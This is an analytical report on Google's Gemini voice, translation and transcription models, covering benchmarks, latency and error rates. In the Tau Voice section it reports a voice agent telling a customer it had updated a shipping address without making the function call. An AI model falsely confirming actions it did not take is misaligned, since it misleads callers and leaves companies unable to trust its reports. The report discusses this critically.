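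With 3.8 Live, developers can also choose what happens when a background result comes in:

- **Silent:** the model takes in the result but doesn't mention it unless the user asks.
- **When idle:** the model waits for a gap in the conversation. This is the default.
- **Interrupt:** the model announces the result at once and abandons whatever it was answering. In Google Cloud's example, the user never finds out what time it is in New York.

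If three lookups finish separately under the default setting, the model makes three announcements, so Google Cloud advises developers to send the results together or mark all but the last as silent. Even then, the model occasionally talks about a result marked as silent.

3.8 Live Extended Thinking doesn't accept these settings, and the server ends the session if an app sends one. If a developer switched an existing app from 3.8 Live to Extended Thinking without removing the setting, conversations would break off when the first result arrived.

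Support for background calls has varied between generations. According to Google's *Tool use with Live API*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Live could make both background and blocking calls, but 3.1 Flash Live could make only blocking ones. Google Cloud's newer instructions cover both kinds for the 3.8 models. Those instructions predate Gemini 4 Live, so a developer moving to that model should test both kinds before relying on either.

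Pydantic, which makes a framework for building AI agents, says Gemini normally pauses during a function call unless the developer turns on background calls. This is the reverse of Google Cloud's default. The framework may set this itself, or its documentation may reflect older models. Pydantic also warns that a very fast background result can cut off a sentence the model has barely started, so having the model pause is better for lookups that take a fraction of a second.

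Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* also says developers can't combine Google's built-in search with their own functions. An airline's agent that can change bookings therefore can't use the built-in search to find out why an airport has closed. The airline would have to supply that information through its own function.

### ComplexFuncBench Audio

Google has measured function calling with ComplexFuncBench Audio, in which a model makes a series of calls to arrange travel. Later calls depend on earlier ones. The model might need a hotel's ID before it can check for a free room there. Errors add up over such a series, so a model that got each call right 98% of the time would get five in a row right only about 90% of the time.

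The original test was in text. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company converted each prompt to synthetic speech for the audio version, ran the test through its own Live API, and scored the results with the original test's software.

In December 2025, Xu and Sainath reported a score of 71.5% for the improved Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which they presented as the leading result. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8% at its slower, high thinking level, with about two-thirds fewer errors. Google does not appear to have published a score for any later model.

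A synthetic voice reading written prompts is much easier to follow than Mr. Okafor in his taxi, because the speech has no unfinished sentences or changes of mind. The conversation is also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't include a caller who gets annoyed by a misunderstanding, or who doesn't notice it and carries on.

### Tau Voice

Google's main accuracy figure for Gemini 4 Live comes from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which extends a text test of customer-service agents to spoken calls in which the customer replies to the agent. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds such agents.

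The test has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecommunications and 50 at an airline. In each, the language model GPT-4.1 plays a customer with a specific request, such as exchanging an item and correcting an address. A speech synthesizer gives the customer one of seven voices. The voice agent has to hold the conversation, follow the company's rules and call functions that read or change a database.

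The simulation sends sound in both directions at once, in 200-millisecond slices, so the two sides can talk over each other. Its clock can stop while GPT-4.1 generates the simulated customer's next action, so a delay in that step doesn't add a pause to the call.

Ray and colleagues ran every task under two conditions, both with telephone-quality sound. In the clean condition, customers had American accents, called from quiet places and didn't interrupt. The realistic condition added other accents, background chatter or traffic, and a sudden noise such as a barking dog about once a minute. Small pieces of the sound also went missing, and customers coughed, said "mm-hmm", interrupted the agent and sometimes spoke to someone else in the room.

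After the call, software compares the database with the state it should be in. If a customer asks for an exchange and an address change but the agent makes only the exchange, the agent fails the whole task. A language model also checks that the agent gave the customer the information the task required.

In one three-minute retail call, Gemini started talking after eight seconds, while the customer was still explaining he had two problems. Later, he interrupted to say he wanted to deal with his jigsaw puzzle first. Gemini correctly stopped talking, but then said nothing for five seconds. When he asked someone else to give him a moment, Gemini told him to take his time.

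Ray and colleagues tested one voice model each from Google, OpenAI and xAI and compared them with two OpenAI models that did the same tasks in text. For the voice models, the first figure is the success rate under clean conditions and the second is the rate under realistic conditions.

| Model | All tasks | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in text | 85% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
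| GPT-4.1, in text | 54% | 76% | 53% | 34% |
| xAI Grok Voice Agent | 51% / 38% | 48% / 39% | 46% / 36% | 58% / 40% |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% / 35% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 31% / 26% | 45% / 30% | 28% / 30% | 20% / 18% |

Google's model came last in every column. It seems to be the December 2025 version that scored 71.5% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, which tests fixed series of travel bookings, yet it failed about seven in ten of these calls even on a quiet line. Its score fell less than its rivals' scores when conditions got worse, but it also started lower.

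On the retail tasks, adding only noise lowered Gemini's score by 4 percentage points. Adding only accents lowered it by 1 point, compared with 18 for xAI's model. Interruptions and other turn-taking complications lowered Gemini's score by 11 points. The accents came from a speech synthesizer, and Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative. All the calls were in English.

Fortin and Schaeff (2026) introduced the next model in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* and stressed that it completed more tasks in noisy places. The retail results suggest that better turn-taking could help more than better handling of noise. Google's later models did much better on Artificial Analysis' turn-taking tests, which probably explains some of their progress on customer-service calls.

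Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on the second version of Tau Voice, apparently at the high thinking level. McNeal reported this as about a 14% improvement on the last model but didn't specify percentage points or a relative gain, so the earlier model scored about 66% or about 70%. McNeal gave no rivals' scores on version 2 and didn't describe how it differs from version 1. The tasks or customers in version 2 may be easier, so the rise from 26% or 31% to 79.6% doesn't measure how much Google's models improved.

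### What a score near 80% means for callers

About one in five simulated customers finished the call without getting everything they had asked for. At that rate, an airline that takes 1,000 such calls a day would have about 200 unhappy customers, or about 200 calls for its human staff to handle if the agent detects its failures.

Some callers would try again. If failures happened at random, the chance of success within two calls would be

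$$1 - (1 - 0.796)^2 \approx 0.96.$$

But the failures on version 1 followed a pattern. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found that the most common obstacle was confirming the customer's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out letter by letter, and they couldn't do anything else until those details were right. A customer whose surname the model mishears on one call may well have the same trouble on the next.

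That finding conflicts with Google DeepMind's claim that its live models handle phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses "reliably and accurately". The claim covers newer models than the one Ray and colleagues tested, and those models may have improved. An overall score of 79.6% doesn't show whether they have, because it combines misheard names with every other kind of mistake.

Better hearing alone would not fix the problem. Among tasks that text models completed but most voice models failed even under clean conditions, the two raters attributed 13 failures to the agent's reasoning and 10 to mishearing. Some agents handled the first part of a request and left out the rest. One told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address," without making a function call. Artificial Analysis noticed the same fault in 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting. This is worse for the caller than an obvious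 failure, because they have no reason to check the address until the parcel goes to the old one.

Developers can tell the model to wait for a result before confirming anything, but it may not always do so. The December 2025 model followed developers' instructions 90% of the time, up from 84%, according to Xu and Sainath. It is safer for the company's own software to send the customer a confirmation by text message or email only after the database has changed, so that the confirmation doesn't depend on what the model said.

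Text agents make mistakes too. GPT-5 failed 15% of the version 1 tasks. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that this text model scored only 38.1% on a related test set in banking. A bank therefore can't assume that Gemini 4 Live would complete 80% of its calls, because success depends heavily on how complicated the tasks are.

Repeated runs of Tau Voice give similar but not identical averages. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice. Under clean conditions, the voice models' success rates ranged from 45% to 71% in the main results and from 42% to 68% with both runs combined. If the main results come from the first run, the second was about six points lower at each end of the range. A lead of two or three points between models on this test could therefore easily be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Live's gain over its predecessor is probably real. The averages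 don't show whether the same requests failed both times, which a caller would need to know to decide whether to try again after a failure.

In 14 of the 91 failed calls, the simulated customer made the first serious mistake, so the agents were somewhat better than their scores suggest. But the simulation also made the task easier, because the customers were more patient than real people and never forgot anything, and every function returned its result instantly. Tau Voice is therefore a poor test of how well a model handles background function calls, where the difficulty comes from slow results.

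Real callers also correct themselves mid-sentence ("Friday, no, sorry, Saturday"), and a model that acts on the first half books the wrong day. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests this with recordings of people who hesitate, start again or change a detail as they speak, although its functions also respond instantly. Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge measures how well models handle such corrections and keep track of long conversations, but it doesn't focus on function calls. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% on it at the high thinking level. At the same level, the model scored 90.8% on the synthetic travel requests.

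Real people have had more success with simpler tasks. In Artificial Analysis' everyday test calls, Gemini 4 Live and 3.8 Live both completed more than 90% of the tasks, with the older model slightly ahead.

Reports from developers and companies are harder to weigh. In the thread *Live API Native Model doesnt do Function Calls* on Google's developer forum, someone replying on Google's behalf recommended the September 2025 version of 2.5 Flash Native Audio as much better at function calling. A developer tried it, answered that it had the same problems, "if not worse", and posted steps to reproduce them. People rarely post on a help forum about software that works, so the thread doesn't show how common the problem was.

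The companies that Google quoted in its December 2025 announcement were all pleased. United Wholesale Mortgage, an American lender, said that its voice agent Mia, combined with Google's model, had helped generate more than 14,000 loans. Newo.ai, which sells AI receptionists, praised the model's ability to pick out the main speaker in a noisy room. Google chose these statements, and none of them included the number of calls that went wrong.

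## Live speech translation

A Live Translate model translates speech aloud into another language, starting before the speaker has finished. Interpreters call this simultaneous translation. In consecutive translation, the interpreter waits until the speaker stops, which roughly doubles the length of a conversation. Live Translate models do not answer questions or call outside software.

Simultaneous translation is hard mainly because languages put their words in different orders. The system must constantly choose whether to translate what it has heard so far or wait to hear more. Unlike a caption, which software can correct on screen a second later, a spoken word can't be changed once the listener has heard it.

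### Waiting for the verb

Hindi normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence. Suppose a woman says:

*Ravi kal apni bahan ke saath Dilli gaya.*

This means "Ravi went to Delhi with his sister yesterday", but the Hindi word order is closer to "Ravi yesterday his sister with Delhi went". English needs the verb straight after "Ravi", but the verb is the last word the woman says.

*Kal* adds a second problem, because it can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow". Listeners work out which from the verb. If she had changed only the last word, from *gaya* to *jaega*, the sentence would mean that Ravi will go to Delhi tomorrow.

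A system translating her into English could say "Ravi" and then fall silent, which sounds odd. It could guess "went" from the earlier conversation, but if it guessed wrong it would have to correct itself aloud. Otherwise it has to wait for the verb before speaking, and the wait grows with every detail she puts before the verb, such as which train Ravi took and why.

Translating from English into Hindi causes a different delay. The system hears "went" almost at once but has to hold it until the end of the Hindi sentence. "Yesterday" comes last in the English sentence but would usually come near the start in Hindi. Spanish and English have much more similar word order, so a system can often translate between them by following a few words behind the speaker.

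### A two-second delay

*Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes how an earlier Google system timed its speech. Google added the system to Google Meet and its Pixel 10 phones before the Live Translate models came out. The system normally translates about two seconds behind the speaker, a delay it learned in training.

To train it, Google's engineers needed recordings in which each translated word came at a suitable time after the original. They made their own:

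1. A speech recognizer transcribed a recording, and alignment software found when the speaker said each word.
2. A translation model translated the transcript, and the software matched the translated words with the original ones.
3. A speech synthesizer read out the translation in a voice like the speaker's, and the software found the time of each translated word.

The engineers combined the three sets of matches to work out the delay between each original word and its translation. They threw out examples in which the words didn't line up or the delay was unsuitable.

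In training, they shifted the translated sound later by a chosen delay, $d$. In simplified form, the model learned to predict the translated sound $y$ for moment $t$ from the original sound $x$ up to moment $t + d$:

$$p\,(y_t \mid x_{t+d-10}, \dots, x_{t+d},\ y_{<t})$$

Times are in seconds. The 10 reflects the model's use of a summary of the last ten seconds of input, and $y_{<t}$ is the translation generated so far. With $d = 2$, the model has received two seconds of audio beyond the moment it is translating, or about five words at an ordinary speaking speed.

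In tests on Spanish and English, longer delays gave better translations because the model had more context. Misiunas and Ablavatski considered a two-second delay suitable for most languages. But the sentence about Ravi takes about three seconds to say, so a model that had to produce "Ravi went" two seconds after hearing "Ravi" would still have to guess the verb.

The version Google released translated only between English and five languages: Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Misiunas and Ablavatski reported promising early results in Hindi. They planned to make the delay more flexible so that the system could adjust to languages with a very different word order from English.

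Google does not appear to have published the method its Gemini models use to time their translations. When it announced 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026, Google said that the model balances waiting for context against staying in sync with the speaker, but that statement does not explain how. The model could use a fixed delay or a flexible one, or it could have learned from examples when to speak, without an explicit rule.

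### Gemini 3.5 Live Translate

3.5 Live Translate processes a conversation as one continuous stream, whereas the Live models divide it into turns. According to Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the app sends audio in 100-millisecond chunks and receives translated speech while the person is still talking. Developers can also request transcripts of the original and the translation.

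The developer chooses the language to translate into, and the model detects the language being spoken. People can speak several languages in one session without anyone changing a setting. Google's list of languages has 78 entries, or 76 if Chinese and Portuguese, which each appear twice, are counted once. It includes Kinyarwanda, Sundanese and Sinhala.

Google designed the model to keep the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, so a worried question should still sound worried in translation. The cascaded systems that Misiunas and Ablavatski wanted to replace spoke the translation in a general-purpose voice, which lost most of these qualities.

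The model lacks several abilities that the Live models have. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* lists thinking and function calls as unsupported, and the developer guide says the model doesn't accept instructions either. A conference organizer therefore can't give it a list of speakers' names or tell it how to translate a technical term.

By default, the model stays silent when someone is already speaking the target language. For a two-way conversation, an app could therefore send the same audio to two sessions, one translating into English and the other into Hindi, and each would respond only to the speaker of the other language. Developers can also have the model repeat speech already in the target language, which suits a listener who hears only the translated channel.

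Google's earlier trial, in December 2025, still partly required speakers to take turns. Xu and Sainath described an English speaker hearing a Hindi speaker's words in English through headphones in real time. The phone played the Hindi translation only after the English speaker had finished.

### The faster start of Gemini 4 Live Translate

Gemini 4 Live Translate also covers more than 70 languages. It starts sooner, is more accurate, and adds automatic echo reduction. A phone's microphone can pick up a translation played through its loudspeaker. In an app with one session for each language, the English session could then translate the Hindi translation back into English. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports that Google improved how it handles echo so that the Translate app is less likely to translate its own speech.

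Google said the wait before a translation starts had fallen from over three seconds to under two, as McNeal reported. Google's evaluation, which GeekRadar describes in more detail, also measured the delay later in the speech and the quality of the translation:

| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening wait | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average word lag | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
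| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The opening wait is the time between the speaker starting and the first sound of the translation. To measure word lag, Google matches words in the original with their translations and takes the time from the end of each original word to the start of its translation. The opening wait fell by 1.37 seconds (43%), but the average word lag rose by 0.81 seconds (20%).

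The sentence about Ravi shows how a system can start sooner and still fall further behind the speaker. If it outputs "Ravi" immediately and then waits for the verb, its opening wait is short, but "went", "Delhi" and "sister" all come later. A system that outputs nothing until it receives the verb has a much longer opening wait, but it may deliver the rest of the sentence just as soon.

A listener using Gemini 4 Live Translate stays about five seconds behind the speaker on average, and the lag doesn't build up with every word. That delay is tolerable during a lecture but more awkward on a boat trip through Chicago, which Google used to demonstrate translation from English to Hindi. A Hindi-speaking passenger may hear the guide's "on your left" after the boat has passed the building.

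In a conversation, the lag occurs twice, once for the question and once for the answer. At the average lag, translation would add about 9.6 seconds to each exchange with Gemini 4 Live Translate and 8 seconds with the older model. Grab, a ride-hailing company, has been testing 3.5 Live Translate to help drivers and travelers communicate at pickups. A driver who asks "Which entrance are you at?" could wait longer for the answer with the newer model, even though it starts speaking sooner.

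Google engineers Misiunas and Ablavatski wrote that the 4 to 5 second delay of older cascaded systems forced people to take turns, and gave this as a reason for building a faster system. The word lag of Gemini 4 Live Translate falls in the same range. However, Misiunas and Ablavatski didn't explain how they had measured the older systems, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

The longer lag may also explain part of the rise in quality. Gemini 4 Live Translate might say a safe first word early and then hold back the rest until it has more context, and more context improved translations in the Spanish and English tests. Google reported better results for pairs of languages with very different word orders, such as English and Hindi, where waiting should help most. But the lag could also have grown because the new model speaks more slowly or uses more words. The averages don't show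 which explanation is right.

### Twelve language pairs out of 2,000

Google's evaluation used 1,500 speech segments across 12 language pairs, including German to English, English to Hindi and English to Japanese. If Google divided the segments evenly, each pair had 125. Google ran the test through the Live API, so someone using the Translate app on a busy street may get different timings.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), Google scored the older model's translations with AutoMQM, software that finds errors in a translation, sorts them into categories and calculates a score. Google probably used the same method for the December scores, which GeekRadar describes as an automated evaluation of translation errors.

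A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that the model translated 64% of the words correctly, and it doesn't show how often a listener would misunderstand. Saying that Ravi's trip is tomorrow when it was yesterday may get only a word or two wrong, but it matters far more than several clumsy phrases. An error-based score can give serious errors more weight, but the average still doesn't show how many there were.

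In November, Google DeepMind advertised 2,000 language pairs for 3.5 Live Translate. Seventy languages can form

$$\frac{70 \times 69}{2} = 2{,}415$$

pairs, so Google seems to have counted each pair once and rounded down. The 12 tested pairs are 0.6% of 2,000. Since translating from Hindi is a different task from translating into it, 2,000 pairs amount to 4,000 tasks, and the test covered about 0.3% of them.

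A small random sample could still be informative, but a company is more likely to test languages that many of its customers speak. All three pairs that GeekRadar names include English, for which training data is plentiful. A good result for English to Hindi is therefore weak evidence about Sinhala to Icelandic, which is also on Google's list. The evaluation supports the claim that the new model translates better on average in the tested pairs. The figure of 2,000 is the number of combinations a user can select and does not measure how well each one works.

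### Known faults

Google DeepMind warns in its June model card that the translated voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. Someone following a meeting by ear could then attribute an objection to the wrong colleague. Google says in its developer guide that the model sometimes assigns the wrong gender because of how the speech starts. In August, Google DeepMind left the change of gender off its list of limitations but kept the other voice problems.

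The model can also have trouble identifying languages when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or switch quickly between languages. Such switching is common in India, where many people mix Hindi and English within a sentence. According to the developer guide, these mistakes should affect only the transcript of the original speech, and the translation should still be accurate. The model card also lists the problem but does not limit it to the transcript.

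Some background sound gets through the model's noise filter. If a developer has set the model to repeat speech that is already in the target language, noise or music can also cause it to produce sounds that were not in the original.

Developers have reported other faults on Google's forum. In *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, one developer reported that the end of the spoken translation was cut off even though the written version was often complete. This would be especially harmful in Hindi, where the lost word could be the verb. Hindi uses the same word, *kal*, for "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so without the verb a listener might not know what the speaker was describing or whether it had already happened.

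In *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*, another developer reports that the model sometimes produced English when set to translate into Spanish. English is the default target language, so the Spanish setting may sometimes have failed to reach the model. Both developers were using the preview version, and Google may have fixed these faults before it made the model generally available.

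Gemini 4 Live Translate may have inherited some of 3.5 Live Translate's limitations. *Gemini 4 Live Translate*, a summary of Google's new model card by the software directory TrustList, says the model builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the basis for 3.5 Live Translate. The summary covers the inputs, outputs and availability listed on the card but no limitations, so it doesn't show whether Google repeated its earlier warnings. McNeal reports that Google claims a more consistent voice, which suggests that it has at least worked on the shifting voices.

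### Comparing Google with its rivals

Google also claims that Gemini 4 Live Translate starts fastest, sounds natural and most closely matches the speaker's voice. McNeal reported these claims without naming the systems Google had compared it with. The scores GeekRadar published are for Google's own two models.

Google based its claims on the Pareto frontier of translation quality and delay. A system is on this frontier if no other system in the comparison beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The result depends on which delay Google counts. Gemini 4 Live Translate translates better than 3.5 Live Translate and has a shorter opening wait. But its average word lag is longer, so both models would be on the frontier if Google counted that delay instead. A rival that started later but lagged less could therefore look worse in a chart of opening waits and still be easier to use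 in conversation.

Apple offers live translation through its AirPods, and Microsoft offers it in Teams meetings. Google's published figures don't show whether either is faster or more accurate than Gemini 4 Live Translate, and none of the four scores in Artificial Analysis' index of speech models involves translation. A useful independent test would play the same recordings to every system and report the word lag, the opening wait and the serious errors for each language pair in each direction.

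## Transcription

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe turns finished recordings, such as meetings or voice notes, into text. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live transcribes speech as it arrives, which suits captions and dictation. Both detect the language automatically and can transcribe speech that switches languages partway through.

### Recordings and live streams

When the model transcribes a recording, it can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning, but live captions have to appear before the sentence is finished. In many American accents "mare" and "mayor" sound the same, so a live caption might first read "the mayor won the race" and change to "the mare won the race" when the speaker adds "by two lengths".

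Transcribe Live sends two kinds of text, called interim and finalized in Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API*. Interim text appears while someone is speaking and can change. Finalized text follows when the speaker pauses, and the model doesn't revise it. A captioning app can show the interim text but should store only the finalized version.

For most streaming models, the last revision improves accuracy only slightly. In June, before Google released Transcribe Live, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared error rates for the first text each model returned after a speaker stopped and the first text it finalized. The finalized text's error rate was about 0.7 percentage points lower on average, though one Mistral model's fell from 9.6% to 5.3%. The comparison didn't cover words that changed while the speaker was still talking.

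The two Google models offer different options, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* and the live guide:

| | 3.5 Transcribe | 3.5 Transcribe Live |
|---|---|---|
| Longest audio | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timestamps | 10 minutes per session |
| Speaker labels | Up to 8 speakers | No |
| Timestamps | For each word | For each utterance |
| Custom terms | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
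| Smart mode (tidied text) | Yes | Yes |

Google calls speaker labels experimental for conversations among three or more people, which include most meetings. Word timestamps make the transcript less accurate. Transcribing an hour-long lecture live takes at least six sessions, and the app has to join them without losing words in between.

A live session can also stop returning text without warning. A developer reported this on Google's forum in *Gemini-3.5-transcribe-live sessions stay connected but silently stop returning transcripts*, and said that text came back only after a restart. A deaf person reading the captions could not tell this failure from a pause in the speech.

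### What changed from Chirp 3

Google's older recognizer, Chirp 3, already had several of these features. According to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription*, it accepts custom terms, detects the main language and labels speakers in recordings.

The list of fully supported languages has not grown either. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists 29 of 86 languages and regional variants as supported, the same 29 that were already generally available in Chirp 3. It lists the other 57 as experimental, although Google advertises more than 85 languages for the new models.

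Custom terms help with words that the model can't spell from sound alone. For example, a clinic can specify whether a patient's name is spelled Catherine or Kathryn, or supply the name of a drug that went on sale after the model's knowledge cutoff. Google recommends no more than about 100 terms, all unusual words or names. The model follows the list more reliably if the developer also specifies the language.

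The bigger changes come from building the transcriber on a general language model. Chirp 3 transcribes in whichever language is most common in the recording, while the new models can switch between languages. They can also rewrite what they transcribe. Google's *Audio transcription* describes a smart mode that removes "um" and "uh", applies the speaker's corrections and turns a spoken list into a numbered one. In Google's example, a speaker suggests meeting on Tuesday, then changes it to "Wednesday at two". The transcript mentions only Wednesday and gives the time as "2:00 PM".

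The speaker in that example never said "PM". It's a sensible guess for a meeting, but a nurse dictating the time of a night-time dose could end up with a record twelve hours out. Smart mode would also be a poor choice for a witness statement, because an investigator learns more from "the car was red, no, blue" than from "the car was blue". The default mode keeps every word. Developers can't combine smart mode with word timestamps or speaker labels, which makes it harder to find the original passage and check it.

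According to Android Authority, the model can also pass spoken requests, such as one for an image, to other Gemini models. At launch, this worked in the Gemini app for macOS, and support for developers was planned.

Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) found that systems combining a speech encoder with a large language model made the fewest errors when transcribing English.

### Word error rate

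The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate (WER). Software aligns the transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words ($S$, for substitutions), the missing words ($D$, for deletions) and the added words ($I$, for insertions). It then divides the total by the number of words spoken, $N$:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In an example from Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, a patient tells a doctor, "I don't see that larger circular rash." That is seven words. Here are two possible transcripts:

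| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| I don't see large circular rash there | "larger" wrong, "that" missing, "there" added | 3/7 = 43% |
| I see that larger circular rash | "don't" missing | 1/7 = 14% |

The first transcript is clumsy, but a doctor would understand it. The second has a third as many errors. However, one of them is a missing word that makes the patient seem to report a symptom they denied having. Jiang and colleagues found this error in a transcript of a noisy recording. In a 1,500-word consultation, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

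To see how much such errors matter, Jiang and colleagues added background noise to 272 simulated consultations. Whisper large-v3, an open speech recognizer from OpenAI, transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and a language model turned each transcript into a medical note. Steady noise from places such as offices and cafeterias raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. Another language model classified notes as unsafe using facts that physicians had checked. It may have made mistakes, but it applied the same standard to both versions.

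An alternative is to rate errors by their consequences. *WER is Unaware* (2025) rates them by how much they change a reader's understanding of a patient's condition. A wrong address normally scores zero on this scale, but the address might be all that matters to a courier company, so one scale can't suit every use.

### Accuracy and rivals

Google's own figures come from FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud in many languages. Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* gives an error rate of 5.04% for recordings and 5.50% for live speech, so having the whole recording helps only a little. These rates are averages over "a set of top languages and locales" that Google DeepMind doesn't name, which makes them little help to someone who wants to transcribe Icelandic or Hausa, which are both on the experimental list.

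At launch, Google also claimed 2.6% for recordings and 4% for live speech. The first figure matches the independent result in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, so Google probably took it from there. Artificial Analysis uses about eight hours of audio. Speech meant for voice agents counts for half the score, and parliamentary speeches and earnings calls count for a quarter each.

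On November 24, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe was thirteenth of 68 entries. These are some of the results, with speed as a multiple of the recording's length:

| Model | Company | WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20× |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 56× |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 342× |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 103× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | Google | 2.8% | 9× |
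| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | 64× |
| Chirp 3 | Google | 4.3% | 31× |

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 40% fewer errors than Chirp 3 and is more than three times as fast. It is barely more accurate than Google's general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but about 11 times faster. Microsoft's model is more accurate and faster than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe.

The best model would make 17 mistakes in 1,000 words, and Google's would make 26. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are less informative, because the software around a model also affects its error rate. Whisper large-v3, for example, had an error rate of 4.1% at one hosting company and 10.1% at another.

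For live speech, the most accurate models in the June test were Cartesia's Ink-2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime, with error rates of 3.59% and 3.64%. If Google's 4% comes from the same test, Transcribe Live was slightly less accurate at launch than models available two months earlier.

Error rates are much higher on other recordings. *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026), by the dictation app company Superwhisper, reports an average error rate of 8.2% across eight datasets. The model's error rate was lowest on audiobook readings, at 4.0%. It was 10.7% on meetings and 15.8% on a test that combined earnings calls with a list of special terms.

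Some of those errors may be in the reference transcripts. Annotators for *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) checked a widely used collection of earnings calls and often found the official transcripts wrong. Artificial Analysis uses a corrected version. If Superwhisper used the original, it will have counted some correct words as mistakes. Either way, a company choosing a transcriber for its meetings would learn more from testing transcribers on an hour of its own recordings than from the leaderboard.

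### Words that nobody said

In its August model card, Google DeepMind warns that both transcription models may hallucinate, meaning they may write words with no basis in the audio, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

A transcriber built on a language model chooses each word $w_i$ according to a probability that depends on the audio and on the words it has already written:

$$p\,(w_i \mid \text{audio},\ w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

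Normally the earlier words help the model choose the next one, for example by making "mare" more likely than "mayor" in a report about horse racing. But silence and noise contain no words to guide the choice, so the model relies on what people usually say. Once it has written "thank", "you" becomes likely, and then perhaps "for watching". *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) likewise attributes invented words to models that rely too heavily on their own earlier text and too little on the sound.

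A transcription model should write nothing when no one is speaking, but models are trained on little audio of this kind because engineers usually cut training recordings down to the parts that contain speech, according to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). When Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, it wrote words for 61.9% of 42 near-silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found text in 40.3% of cases, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds and on what researchers count.

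Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because they too consist mostly of speech. Zolkepli searched two collections of clips, both drawing on YouTube, for cases where Whisper had invented words or repeated itself endlessly. These made up 0.41% of the clips in the collection cut to speech and 54.7% in the uncut one. A word error rate of 2.6% is therefore weak evidence of what Gemini 3.5 Transcribe will write when given a recording of an empty room.

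Training a model to output no text when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper that other developers had trained on non-speech audio wrote words for only 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of these models wrote words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

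Models also invent words during real speech. Barański and colleagues had people listen to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and mark the invented text in transcripts from seven models, none of them Google's. Between 21% and 44% of each model's transcripts contained invented text. These rates are far higher than in normal use, because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed. Most of the inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", which readers may not notice. But a language model used to rate severity judged that more than a quarter of each model's inventions seriously distorted the meaning. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost perfect.

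Transcribers built on large language models can fail in other ways too. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation, repetition, the loss of long passages, and carrying out spoken instructions instead of writing them down. For example, if a manager dictates an email to a colleague that includes "please translate this into French", the transcriber should write those words but might translate the email instead.

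The evidence on Google's models is thin and mostly concerns older ones. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played noise to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked what the speaker was saying. Only about 2% of its answers were correct. The question wrongly implied that somebody was speaking, and a transcription request implies this less strongly. The model also scored 0% when asked which of two words was louder, though guessing should get about half right, so the scoring software may have failed to recognize some of its answers.

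*MECAT* (2025) reports contrary evidence from two silent clips. Several models made up speech for them, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy". Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip, and Gemini 3 Pro, on which Google built 3.5 Transcribe, correctly reported none in the first. But two clips are too few to show how often a model makes up speech, and Google may have changed this behavior when it turned Gemini 3 Pro into a transcriber.

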